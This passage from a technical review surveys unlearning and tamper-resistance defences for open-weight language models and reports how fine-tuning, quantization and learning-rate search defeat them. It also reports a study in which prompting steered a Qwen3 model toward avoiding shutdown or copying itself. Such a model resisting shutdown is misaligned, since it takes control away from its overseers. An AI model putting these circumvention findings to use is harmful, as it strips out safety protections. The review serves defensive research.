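They also tried to recover the forgotten answers by drawing answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one, by repeating key words from the question, and by quantizing the model. Quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory, and this rounding can undo unlearning that changed the weights only slightly. On the same Llama model, quantization brought back 85.7% of the answers to direct questions that gradient ascent had suppressed.

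No method did well on all three of forgetting, resistance to recovery and general reasoning. On the Wikidata facts, PALU scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for resistance with the Llama model, but the model kept only 49.9% of its original reasoning score. RMU preserved 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little of the knowledge and resisted recovery poorly.

Xiao and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with RMU, which caused strong forgetting and a large drop in MMLU scores. The two teams used different material, but the contrast also suggests that RMU's settings can move a model far along the tradeoff between forgetting and general performance.

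Qian and colleagues call the pattern an "impossible triangle", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The six methods that failed did not include JensUn or minor-component unlearning, two newer methods that reportedly resist relearning with little loss of usefulness.

### JensUn

Singh and colleagues designed JensUn to avoid damage early in training. Its forget loss trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set, and its retain loss trains it to match the original model's probabilities on other data. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and has a fixed maximum.

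At first, the model gives the refusal a very low probability q. With the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the total size of the forget gradient with respect to the model's raw token scores is 2(1 − q). With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

If q is 0.001, the first is about 2 and the second is about 0.007, nearly 300 times smaller. The retain gradient is zero at the start because the model hasn't changed, so a large forget gradient can do a lot of damage before the retain loss has any effect. With JensUn, the forget and retain gradients grow together.

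Singh and colleagues tested this on 100 facts about five events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all of many rewordings, some preceded by other questions and answers. The win rate compares the model's general answers with the original model's, so 0.50 means equal quality.

| Method | Target facts still recalled | Related questions answered | MMLU | Win rate |
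|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 1% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

JensUn removed slightly more of the target knowledge than the KL version did, but caused less than half as much loss of related knowledge. The subject was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference in damage.

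Training a model to say "No idea" might only teach it to refuse, so the relearning tests are important. Fine-tuning on the retain set brought recall of the forgotten facts back to 23% after 200 steps of unlearning, but only to 3% after 400 steps. In a harder test, a JensUn model fine-tuned on the forgotten facts about two of the events recalled 9 of 60 facts about the other three.

The table's figure for related knowledge comes from the 200-step version. The relearning comparison includes a win rate of 0.53 for the more resistant 400-step version, but no accuracy on related questions. We therefore can't treat the 3% recovery and the 4-point loss of related knowledge as results for one model.

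The historical facts were also deliberately obscure, with fewer connections to the rest of the model's knowledge. When Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove ten famous people from another small model, accuracy on related questions fell from about 60% to 41–42%. Entanglement would lead to such a drop, but the training data may also be responsible, because the retain set consisted of paragraphs about other people, whereas the test used short questions.

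Relearning also depends on the form of the fine-tuning text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of several fictional authors. Fine-tuning it on questions about other authors' names, phrased the same way, restored the forgotten names more effectively than fine-tuning it on different questions about the forgotten authors. An ordinary user could therefore undo unlearning by accident. Yoon and colleagues found that using varied rewordings of the forget set for unlearning reduced relearning and preserved more usefulness. Singh and colleagues likewise trained JensUn on several rewordings of each fact.

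### Minor-component unlearning

Xiao and colleagues investigated why relearning is so quick. They ran a model on the forget set and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation in its activations. Existing unlearning methods mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

Their simplified theory gives the recovered share of the change along a direction as about

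1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By the time a dominant direction has recovered 95%, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3%. By this formula, an attacker who trained a hundred times longer would catch up. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work in practice, because the minor directions hold details of particular texts that related text can't restore.

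Minor-component unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that training changes the minor ones. The researchers combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes widely shared directions from each weight update. They also used MLP Breaking, a forget loss that, like circuit breakers, pushes activations to be unrelated to the original ones. The table shows results for WMDP-Bio on Llama-3.1-8B.

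| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Adding CIR to MLP Breaking raised MMLU by 6 points and halved accuracy after relearning. Both usefulness and tamper-resistance improved, so the tradeoff frontier moved outward. MCU helped much less in this case. The relearning test used only about 29 of the 144 questions, so a difference of 3.3 points is roughly one question. MCU helped more in cybersecurity, where it reduced accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%.

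### How hard were the tests?

The studies tested different things, so the two favourable results don't refute the benchmark's unfavourable one.

| Test | JensUn | MCU | Leak-resistance benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, parameters | 8 billion | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| Reworded or indirect questions | Yes | No | Yes, including multi-step reasoning |
| Fine-tuning on part of the forget set | Yes | Yes | No |
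| Quantization | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on related knowledge | Yes | No | No |

JensUn faced the widest range of attacks, but on obscure historical facts, and its relearning tests used a 3-billion-parameter model. MCU faced a more relevant subject and a harder fine-tuning attack, with 100 passes through four fifths of the forget set. Xiao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the model to reproduce the original model's activations, and biology accuracy reached only 28.0%. (A real attacker who had the original model would simply use it.)

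Even so, these attacks used very little text. The biology forget set had about 430 short sentences, three for each question. An attacker could instead fine-tune on virology textbooks and papers. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were never trained on the dangerous material, withstood fine-tuning on far more text. No comparable evidence supports the claims for JensUn or MCU. Defences that aim to slow down fine-tuning in general face the same kind of attack.

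Xiao and colleagues measured usefulness only with MMLU and a test of how well the model predicts Wikipedia text. Neither would reveal much about whether the model had lost harmless knowledge of virology, which would still make it less useful.

### The subject's share of the cost and the method's

Dual-use facts are useful for both legitimate and harmful work, so a single model that serves everyone can't unlearn them without losing some legitimate uses. A better unlearning method can't avoid this loss, because it only removes the facts more thoroughly. A developer can reduce the loss by choosing a narrower forget set, which leaves attackers more to work with, or by giving verified researchers a version that keeps the facts. If the developer also wants to prevent the removed facts from being deduced, the model must lose some harmless supporting facts too.

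The measured damage to general ability depends mostly on the unlearning method. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by about 20 points, whereas MLP Breaking with CIR removed the same biology knowledge, lowered the score by less than 1 point, and resisted relearning better.

Heavily connected subjects seem harder to remove without damaging related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, but SLD and JensUn show that a better method can avoid much of this damage on the same subject. The size of the remaining loss in biology is uncertain. To estimate it, researchers could test an unlearned model on vaccine design and clinical virology questions outside the forget set, then attack the same model with a large collection of virology texts.

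## Open-weight safeguards: making a released model hard to retrain

A developer who releases a model's weights can't stop people from fine-tuning them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that few people manage it. The model must also stay useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting the weights with noise would be very tamper-resistant but would make the model useless.

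An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to help, so a defence can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and sorts them into two groups. Anchoring defences try to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Self-destruction defences let it become harmful but try to make it lose its general abilities in the process. One self-destruction defence, CTRAP, simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary messages with a fixed error token.

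### Simulating attacks during training

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, is an anchoring defence. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeats these steps:

1. The training program makes copies of the model and fine-tunes each one on harmful data for several steps, as an attacker would, using a range of settings.
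2. It scores each attacked copy with a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attack failed.
3. It works out which change to the copy's weights would lower that loss, and applies the change to the original model. This is an approximation, because tracing the effect of the original weights through every step of the attack would take far more computation.
4. It also adjusts the original model to keep predicting harmless text well, with activations close to those it had before.

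In symbols, the program minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, E is the average over simulated attacks, and the two λs set the balance between tamper-resistance and usefulness. An ordinary unlearning loss scores the model as it is now. L_TR scores the model that an attacker would end up with.

The choice of L_TR mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copies to predict dangerous text as badly as possible, the simulated attack did very badly for its first few steps but soon recovered. Training the copies to spread their probability as evenly as possible over all tokens worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish. The researchers assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood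 hundreds of steps while preserving general capability.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and counted the steps an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed to score above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The table includes RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, for comparison.

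| Learning rate | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 steps | Not reached in 510 steps | Not reached in 510 steps |
| 0.000005 | 30 steps | 40 steps | 126 steps |
| 0.00001 | 20 steps | 30 steps | 66 steps |
| 0.00003 | 10 steps | 23 steps | 66 steps |

TAR held up at the lowest learning rate, with accuracy still at 31% after 510 steps, but a learning rate five times as high defeated it in 126. It slowed the attack by a factor of about three to seven at the higher rates, although an attacker can cheaply try several learning rates. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance independent testers have found for any such method is several hundred steps, while developers of defences often report thousands. They add that models protected by methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

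### TamperBench: paying without getting protection

Hossain and colleagues automated this search for good attack settings in TamperBench. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit on the attacker's loss of capability.

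At least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Under the same attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83.

TAR had the lowest worst-case harmfulness score of the hardened models, but it lowered that score by only 0.12 and reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves with its default settings, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on two other models.

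CTRL and T-Vaccine had an even worse tradeoff. On two Llama models, they cut MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, since most questions in that test have ten possible answers. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks still stayed at 0.70 or more, so attackers could make the models comply even though honest users would find them nearly useless.

This is a reason not to treat lost capability as a sign of protection. In a tradeoff, the developer gets something in return for the loss, but here the original model was almost as safe, so these versions of Llama lie far inside the Pareto frontier. They are weak evidence of how much usefulness a developer would have to give up for a well-designed defence.

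The 10% limit, however, applies to the hardened model's own score, so an attacker who starts with a model that scores 8% may end up with one that complies with every request but has very little knowledge. This offers some protection, but only because the model was nearly useless before the attack, and the attacker can also download a different model.

Some defences may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. In that setting, CRL, the method that did not reduce Llama's capability, lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Similarly, Booster with tuned settings cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but failed under the full attack.

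### Attackers can keep training

Zloczower and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Every defence they surveyed was designed around a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. The developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can then train for longer than the developer planned for, such as 1,000 steps when the developer simulated attacks of 100.

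The researchers tested this by applying six defences to four models and fine-tuning each at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through 9,000 harmful examples three times, and they measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during each run. They kept the data and the training objective fixed, so the attack was not tailored to any particular defence.

All 72 models ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT. That alone doesn't show that the defences failed, since a model could become somewhat more harmful and still be much safer than an undefended one. Stronger evidence of failure comes from Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended version's score.

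Most of the defences delayed the attack without preventing it, but there were exceptions. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and some other models became harmful only as they lost general capability, which is what a self-destruction defence is supposed to achieve. These results cover six existing methods, and the VAA result is a reason not to assume that every future method will fail in the same way.

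### SpecDef: making all training diverge

Rosati and colleagues tried to make the model hard to train on any data. Their method, SpecDef, relies on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on the loss, and where curvature is high, a large step overshoots the bottom.

Suppose a model has only two weights, u and v, and its loss is

½(Lu² + v²)

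where L is the curvature in the direction of u. With a learning rate of η, each step of training multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. If η is greater than 2/L, u grows at every step and training diverges. If L is 100 million, for example, η must be below 0.00000002. At that rate, v needs about 35 million steps to get halfway to its best value.

The attacker's problem is worse with real language models, because many stop learning once the learning rate η is below about 0.000001, where updates are too small to have any numerical effect. If the curvature is high enough, any learning rate large enough to train the model also wrecks it.

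To raise the curvature, SpecDef changes the model's weight matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. Rosati and colleagues proved that the largest curvature L satisfies

L ≥ c · σ₁

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix and c depends on the rest of the network and the data. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a big number α. After each of these matrices, it inserts another that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

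The two changes cancel out, like multiplying a number by 10,000 and then dividing it by 10,000, so the model gives the same answers as before. But training adjusts each matrix separately. The shrinking matrix now receives a hugely stretched input, so a tiny change to one of its weights has an enormous effect on the output. This makes the loss very steep in the direction of that change.

The measured loss of capability is close to zero. Even with α at one billion, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score changed by 0.1 points, and its scores on three other tests changed by at most 1 point. With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore biology knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed diverged, usually after about ten steps. Reliably blocking fine-tuning on harmful requests required an α of one million. Three optimisers (algorithms that choose each update) designed to cope with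 curvature also failed once α was large enough.

The developer must choose α carefully, because a small value can make an attack faster. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, an α of 1,000 failed to prevent harmful fine-tuning, while 10,000 made every run diverge. Applying the defence to ten layers of that model took under 15 seconds.

### What the benchmarks leave out

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it "prevents training on all distributions", which includes medical notes, legal drafting and minority languages. MMLU doesn't measure this loss because it tests only the model as released. SpecDef is therefore the clearest example, among the protections on AI models, of one that shifts the loss of usefulness from the released model to later fine-tuning.

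Casper and colleagues say the freedom to use and adapt open models widens research and makes power less concentrated. They note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. People could still run a SpecDef-protected model privately and study its activations, but they couldn't adapt it by ordinary training.

The defense also causes losses that a capability test wouldn't show. The inserted matrices take up memory. When Rosati and colleagues defended every layer of a small model, it grew from 360 million to 876 million parameters. They also found that quantizing a protected model immediately makes it numerically unstable. They tested quantization as an attack, but many ordinary users quantize models to run them on cheap computers.

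Rosati and colleagues suggest that SpecDef could still be useful where there is no adversary, for instance to keep users from removing safeguards by accident. But users remove safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for some ordinary purpose, and SpecDef would also stop them from achieving that purpose.

### How much an informed attacker has to pay

Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method. If inputs are bounded and network components don't amplify signals too much, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker who understands this can make the model trainable again, and the work required grows linearly with the size of the enlarged model.

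Suppose ordinary fine-tuning can cope with singular values up to m, and the developer has raised the largest to M. The attacker then needs a model about

log M / log m

times as large. If m is 100, an M of one million requires a model three times as large, and an M of one trillion requires one six times as large. The developer has squared M, but the attacker's model has only doubled in size.

The computing resources needed for the attack rose faster than this in an experiment on the small model with every layer defended. Making the protected model trainable again made it about 4 times larger when α was 100,000, 6 times when it was one million and 10 times when it was ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time for each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are a minor inconvenience for a model of this size, but a tenfold increase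 in the size of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would put the attack out of reach for most individuals, though not for a state.

The theorem applies only to defences that work by slowing down training. For these defences, no value of α gives security against a skilled and well-funded attacker, even if honest users give up all their freedom to fine-tune.

An honest user could also fine-tune the model again. The safeguard would therefore mostly restrict people with less expertise or computing power than the attackers the developer most wants to stop.

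### Blocking only chosen capabilities

A better defence would block training on dangerous subjects and allow everything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, attempted this by using the gates inside Llama and Qwen models. Each gate computes a number u from its inputs and applies the function

SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

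When u is large and positive, the output is close to u. When u is far below zero, the output is close to zero and the curve is almost flat. Training adjusts the weights behind a gate in proportion to the curve's slope at u. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0, but its size is only about 0.05 when u is −4 and 0.001 when u is −9. If text about pathogens pushes u far below zero and other text doesn't, training on an attacker's biology data will barely change those weights, but a lawyer can still fine-tune them on contracts.

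The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject and records which gates' u values rise the most. An attacker's training would probably use the same gates. The developer then trains the original model with a penalty whenever forbidden text takes u above a negative threshold at one of those gates. Two further losses suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

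Li and colleagues tested the method on the WMDP questions and on facts about fictional authors whom the models had never read about. The table shows the highest score an attacker reached while keeping at least 90% of the original model's general performance. It covers the tests in which the attacker's training text didn't overlap with the developer's. For the fictional authors, the score is the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicted correctly.

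| Subject and model | No defence | Gradient sealing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr-7B | 66.0% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | 44.1% | 30.9% | 30.1% |
| Authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1% | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| Authors, Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Authors, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 86.2% | 44.6% |
| Authors, Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The results for authors vary so much partly because the score excludes any point at which the model had lost too much general ability. This probably explains why the sealed 8-billion-parameter Llama model looks worse than the undefended one. Without that exclusion, the two were close after five passes through the attacker's data, at 18.0% for the sealed model and 19.6% for the undefended one. On Qwen3.5-9B, sealing gave almost no protection. It did better when the developer had the attacker's exact data, with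 a score of 45.1% after five passes instead of 90.9%, but the attacker still eventually reached 96.1%.

In the biology test, sealing did little better than RMU, which wasn't designed to resist retraining. After 125 steps of the attack, accuracy was 65.4% without a defence, 34.8% with RMU and 34.1% with sealing. In tests by Rosati and colleagues at a similar learning rate, RMU failed within 40 steps. They used a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attack on Zephyr-7B was mild. Li and colleagues used only one learning rate for that attack and stopped after 150 steps.

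Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Li and colleagues sealed three models against facts about fictional authors, then trained them on economics text. Each ended with almost the same prediction error as its undefended counterpart, which is a clear advantage over SpecDef. But the test was easy, because economics has little to do with fictional authors. A harder test would be to seal a model against dangerous virology and then fine-tune it for vaccine research, where the harmless training data would probably use many of the same gates as the dangerous material.

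Measurements of the gates give some reason for concern. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, sealing reduced the average size of the slope by 23% on the attacker's text, but also by 11% on text the developer wanted to leave alone. Ten passes of the attack then reversed about 70% of the reduction on the attacker's text. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

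### Can only the owner steer a model?

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, argues that developers of open-weight models face a more general dilemma over steerability, which is how reliably someone can change a model's behaviour. Developers want to be able to make a model refuse harmful requests or accept being shut down, but they want attackers to have very little ability to steer it. At present, developers and attackers use much the same methods on the same weights, so a model that its owner can steer easily is also easy for others to steer.

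Hoscilowicz's experiment only added short instructions to prompts. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed behaviours such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself in 2.8% of test scenarios when the instruction discouraged them, and in 81.7% when it encouraged them. This shows that one simple kind of steering works in both directions. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning, and it doesn't prove that a developer must give up control to take it away from attackers.

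The argument for a tradeoff is persuasive where the model's owner and an attacker would retrain it in exactly the same way, because a training algorithm gives the same result whoever runs it. But the owner, unlike an attacker, can keep an unprotected copy, continue training it and release a new hardened version later. Users who download the model can't do this, since they start from the same protected weights as the attacker. The loss of steerability therefore mainly affects them.

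Gradient sealing is meant to distinguish users from attackers by their training data, so it can't work if both need the same data. The alternative is to control who can modify the weights. In principle, a developer could release an encrypted model that people could run but not change. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. For now, developers who want to control who can fine-tune a large model have to keep its weights on their own servers and offer fine-tuning as a service.

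## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Most open-weight safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model and make it harder to reach. If the developer filters the training data instead, an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning, which should take far more text than recovering knowledge still in the weights.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Two models can give the same answers and still differ greatly in how fast they learn from the same data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two gave almost identical probabilities for every next word. The bilingual model seemed from its outputs to have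 forgotten Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved alike before the attack, so the fast relearning must have come from something left in the bilingual model's weights. They got the same result when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. This helps explain why methods such as RMU, which only fine-tune an existing model, are so easy to reverse.

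### Filtering 550 billion tokens

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91% of the total, stay in the training data.
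2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes any that it considers even slightly likely (about 1% or more) to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The "strong" filter uses only the keywords. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that contained more science. The "weak" filter adds the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Even running both the keyword filter and the classifier on all the data would take less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

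WMDP-Bio is a poor test of what the models learned, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In another version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
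|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions dropped | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, which would score 25%. Their general ability hardly changed.

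The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 papers on the filtered subject, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

The attack took 17 hours on two processors, roughly 0.2% of the processor time used to train the model, so an attacker could easily continue for longer. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle may be getting good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, and the papers in the datasets came from a public database, so similar text might cost much less. Text that is actually hazardous would probably be harder to get.

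### Why another team needed only 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues appear to contradict this result. When they attacked the strongly filtered model at a learning rate of 0.00001, its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 40.8% to only 47.6% after 510 steps. At a rate of 0.00003, its accuracy passed 60% after about 126 steps.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning text | About 24,000 papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
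| Length of attack | 10,000 steps | Up to 510 steps |
| Examples per step | 16 passages | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Test | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions, or with options hidden | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions |
| Accuracy before the attack | 34.7% or 24.4% | 40.8% |

The difference in starting accuracy comes mostly from the tests. *Deep Ignorance* reports 39.9% accuracy for the same model on the full set of questions, close to the 40.8% that Rosati and colleagues measured. The learning rate matters, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, because *Deep Ignorance* used a rate between the two that Rosati and colleagues tried.

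The fine-tuning text is a better explanation. The filtered model was fine-tuned for 126 steps on about 756 questions and then scored 61.8% on the held-out ones. The unfiltered model, whose training data included all the biology, scored only 52.8% on the full test. A few hundred questions can hardly have taught the filtered model more biology than the unfiltered model learned from its whole training set. Much of the gain probably came from learning how WMDP-Bio questions are written, for instance that the longest answer is often right.

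Some of the gain may still be real knowledge. The guessable questions make up 32% of the full test. If the attacked model got all of them right, it would still have needed about 44% on the others to reach 61.8%, up from 34.7% before the attack. That rise could come from subtler patterns in the questions or from facts that appear in both the training and the test questions. General practice with multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other sources raised its accuracy on the harder questions by only 2 points. Testing the attacked model with the answer options hidden would show more clearly whether it gained real knowledge.

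Even in this attack, filtering did better than the unlearning and hardening methods that Rosati and colleagues tested. At the higher rate, the filtered model lasted nearly twice as long as TAR, the best of them. At the lower rate, none of those methods lasted more than about 70 steps on average, while the filtered model stayed below 60% for all 510. Only SpecDef did better than filtering. The comparison is rough because the other methods protected a more capable Llama model. Rosati and colleagues didn't report the same attack on the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, so we can't tell how many of the 126 steps were due to filtering.

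The 10,000-step figure therefore applies to an attacker who trains on scientific papers, and the model might not resist that many steps of training on other text.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. An article about hydroponic farming might mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

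A 224-million-parameter classifier labels each token using the words on both sides, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. The developer can then mask or remove the medical tokens. With masking, the model still receives these tokens as input but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives it.

Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models, filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than removing whole documents did.

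The advantage grew with model size. To measure it, Rathi and Radford calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, token removal was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering by a factor of about 30. The difference was smaller on exam questions. Both kinds of filtering brought the model's scores close to guessing on one set of medical exams, although token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on others.

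Filtering also resisted fine-tuning better than RMU. To restore the 1.8-billion-parameter model's performance on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. But with every method, larger models were easier to restore relative to the compute used to train them, and resistance declined most steeply for RMU.

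Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Token removal also didn't prevent a model from learning to refuse questions on the filtered subject. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

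Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, developers would have rather coarse control over what it refuses. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make one refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering questions about neurology.

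### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and every dangerous document they miss teaches the model something. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make these mistakes less harmful. Their method, selective gradient masking, trains on all the text but steers the unwanted knowledge into a small set of weights:

1. The developer reserves a few components in every layer for the unwanted subject.
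2. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, the training program changes only the reserved weights.
3. On some of the text labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On all other text, including any dangerous text that the labels missed, training proceeds as normal.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

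Unlabelled text about the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved weights too, because the model already uses them for that subject. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then removed Spanish. They had left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but the final model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

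Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared the method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million |
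| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking was about as hard to reverse as strict filtering, but the model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The method needed 5–6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The model may seem more robust partly because it is slightly weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a biology-filtered model with the same general performance, the two relearned at the same rate late in the attack.

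A single training run can also produce two models, because the developer can save a copy for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, before deleting the reserved weights. This avoids some of the loss that filtering imposes on those users, but the developer would then have to protect the copy from theft. The experiments measured only how well small models predict text, so nobody knows whether the method would remove dangerous abilities from a model thousands of times larger.

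### Paying for robustness with compute

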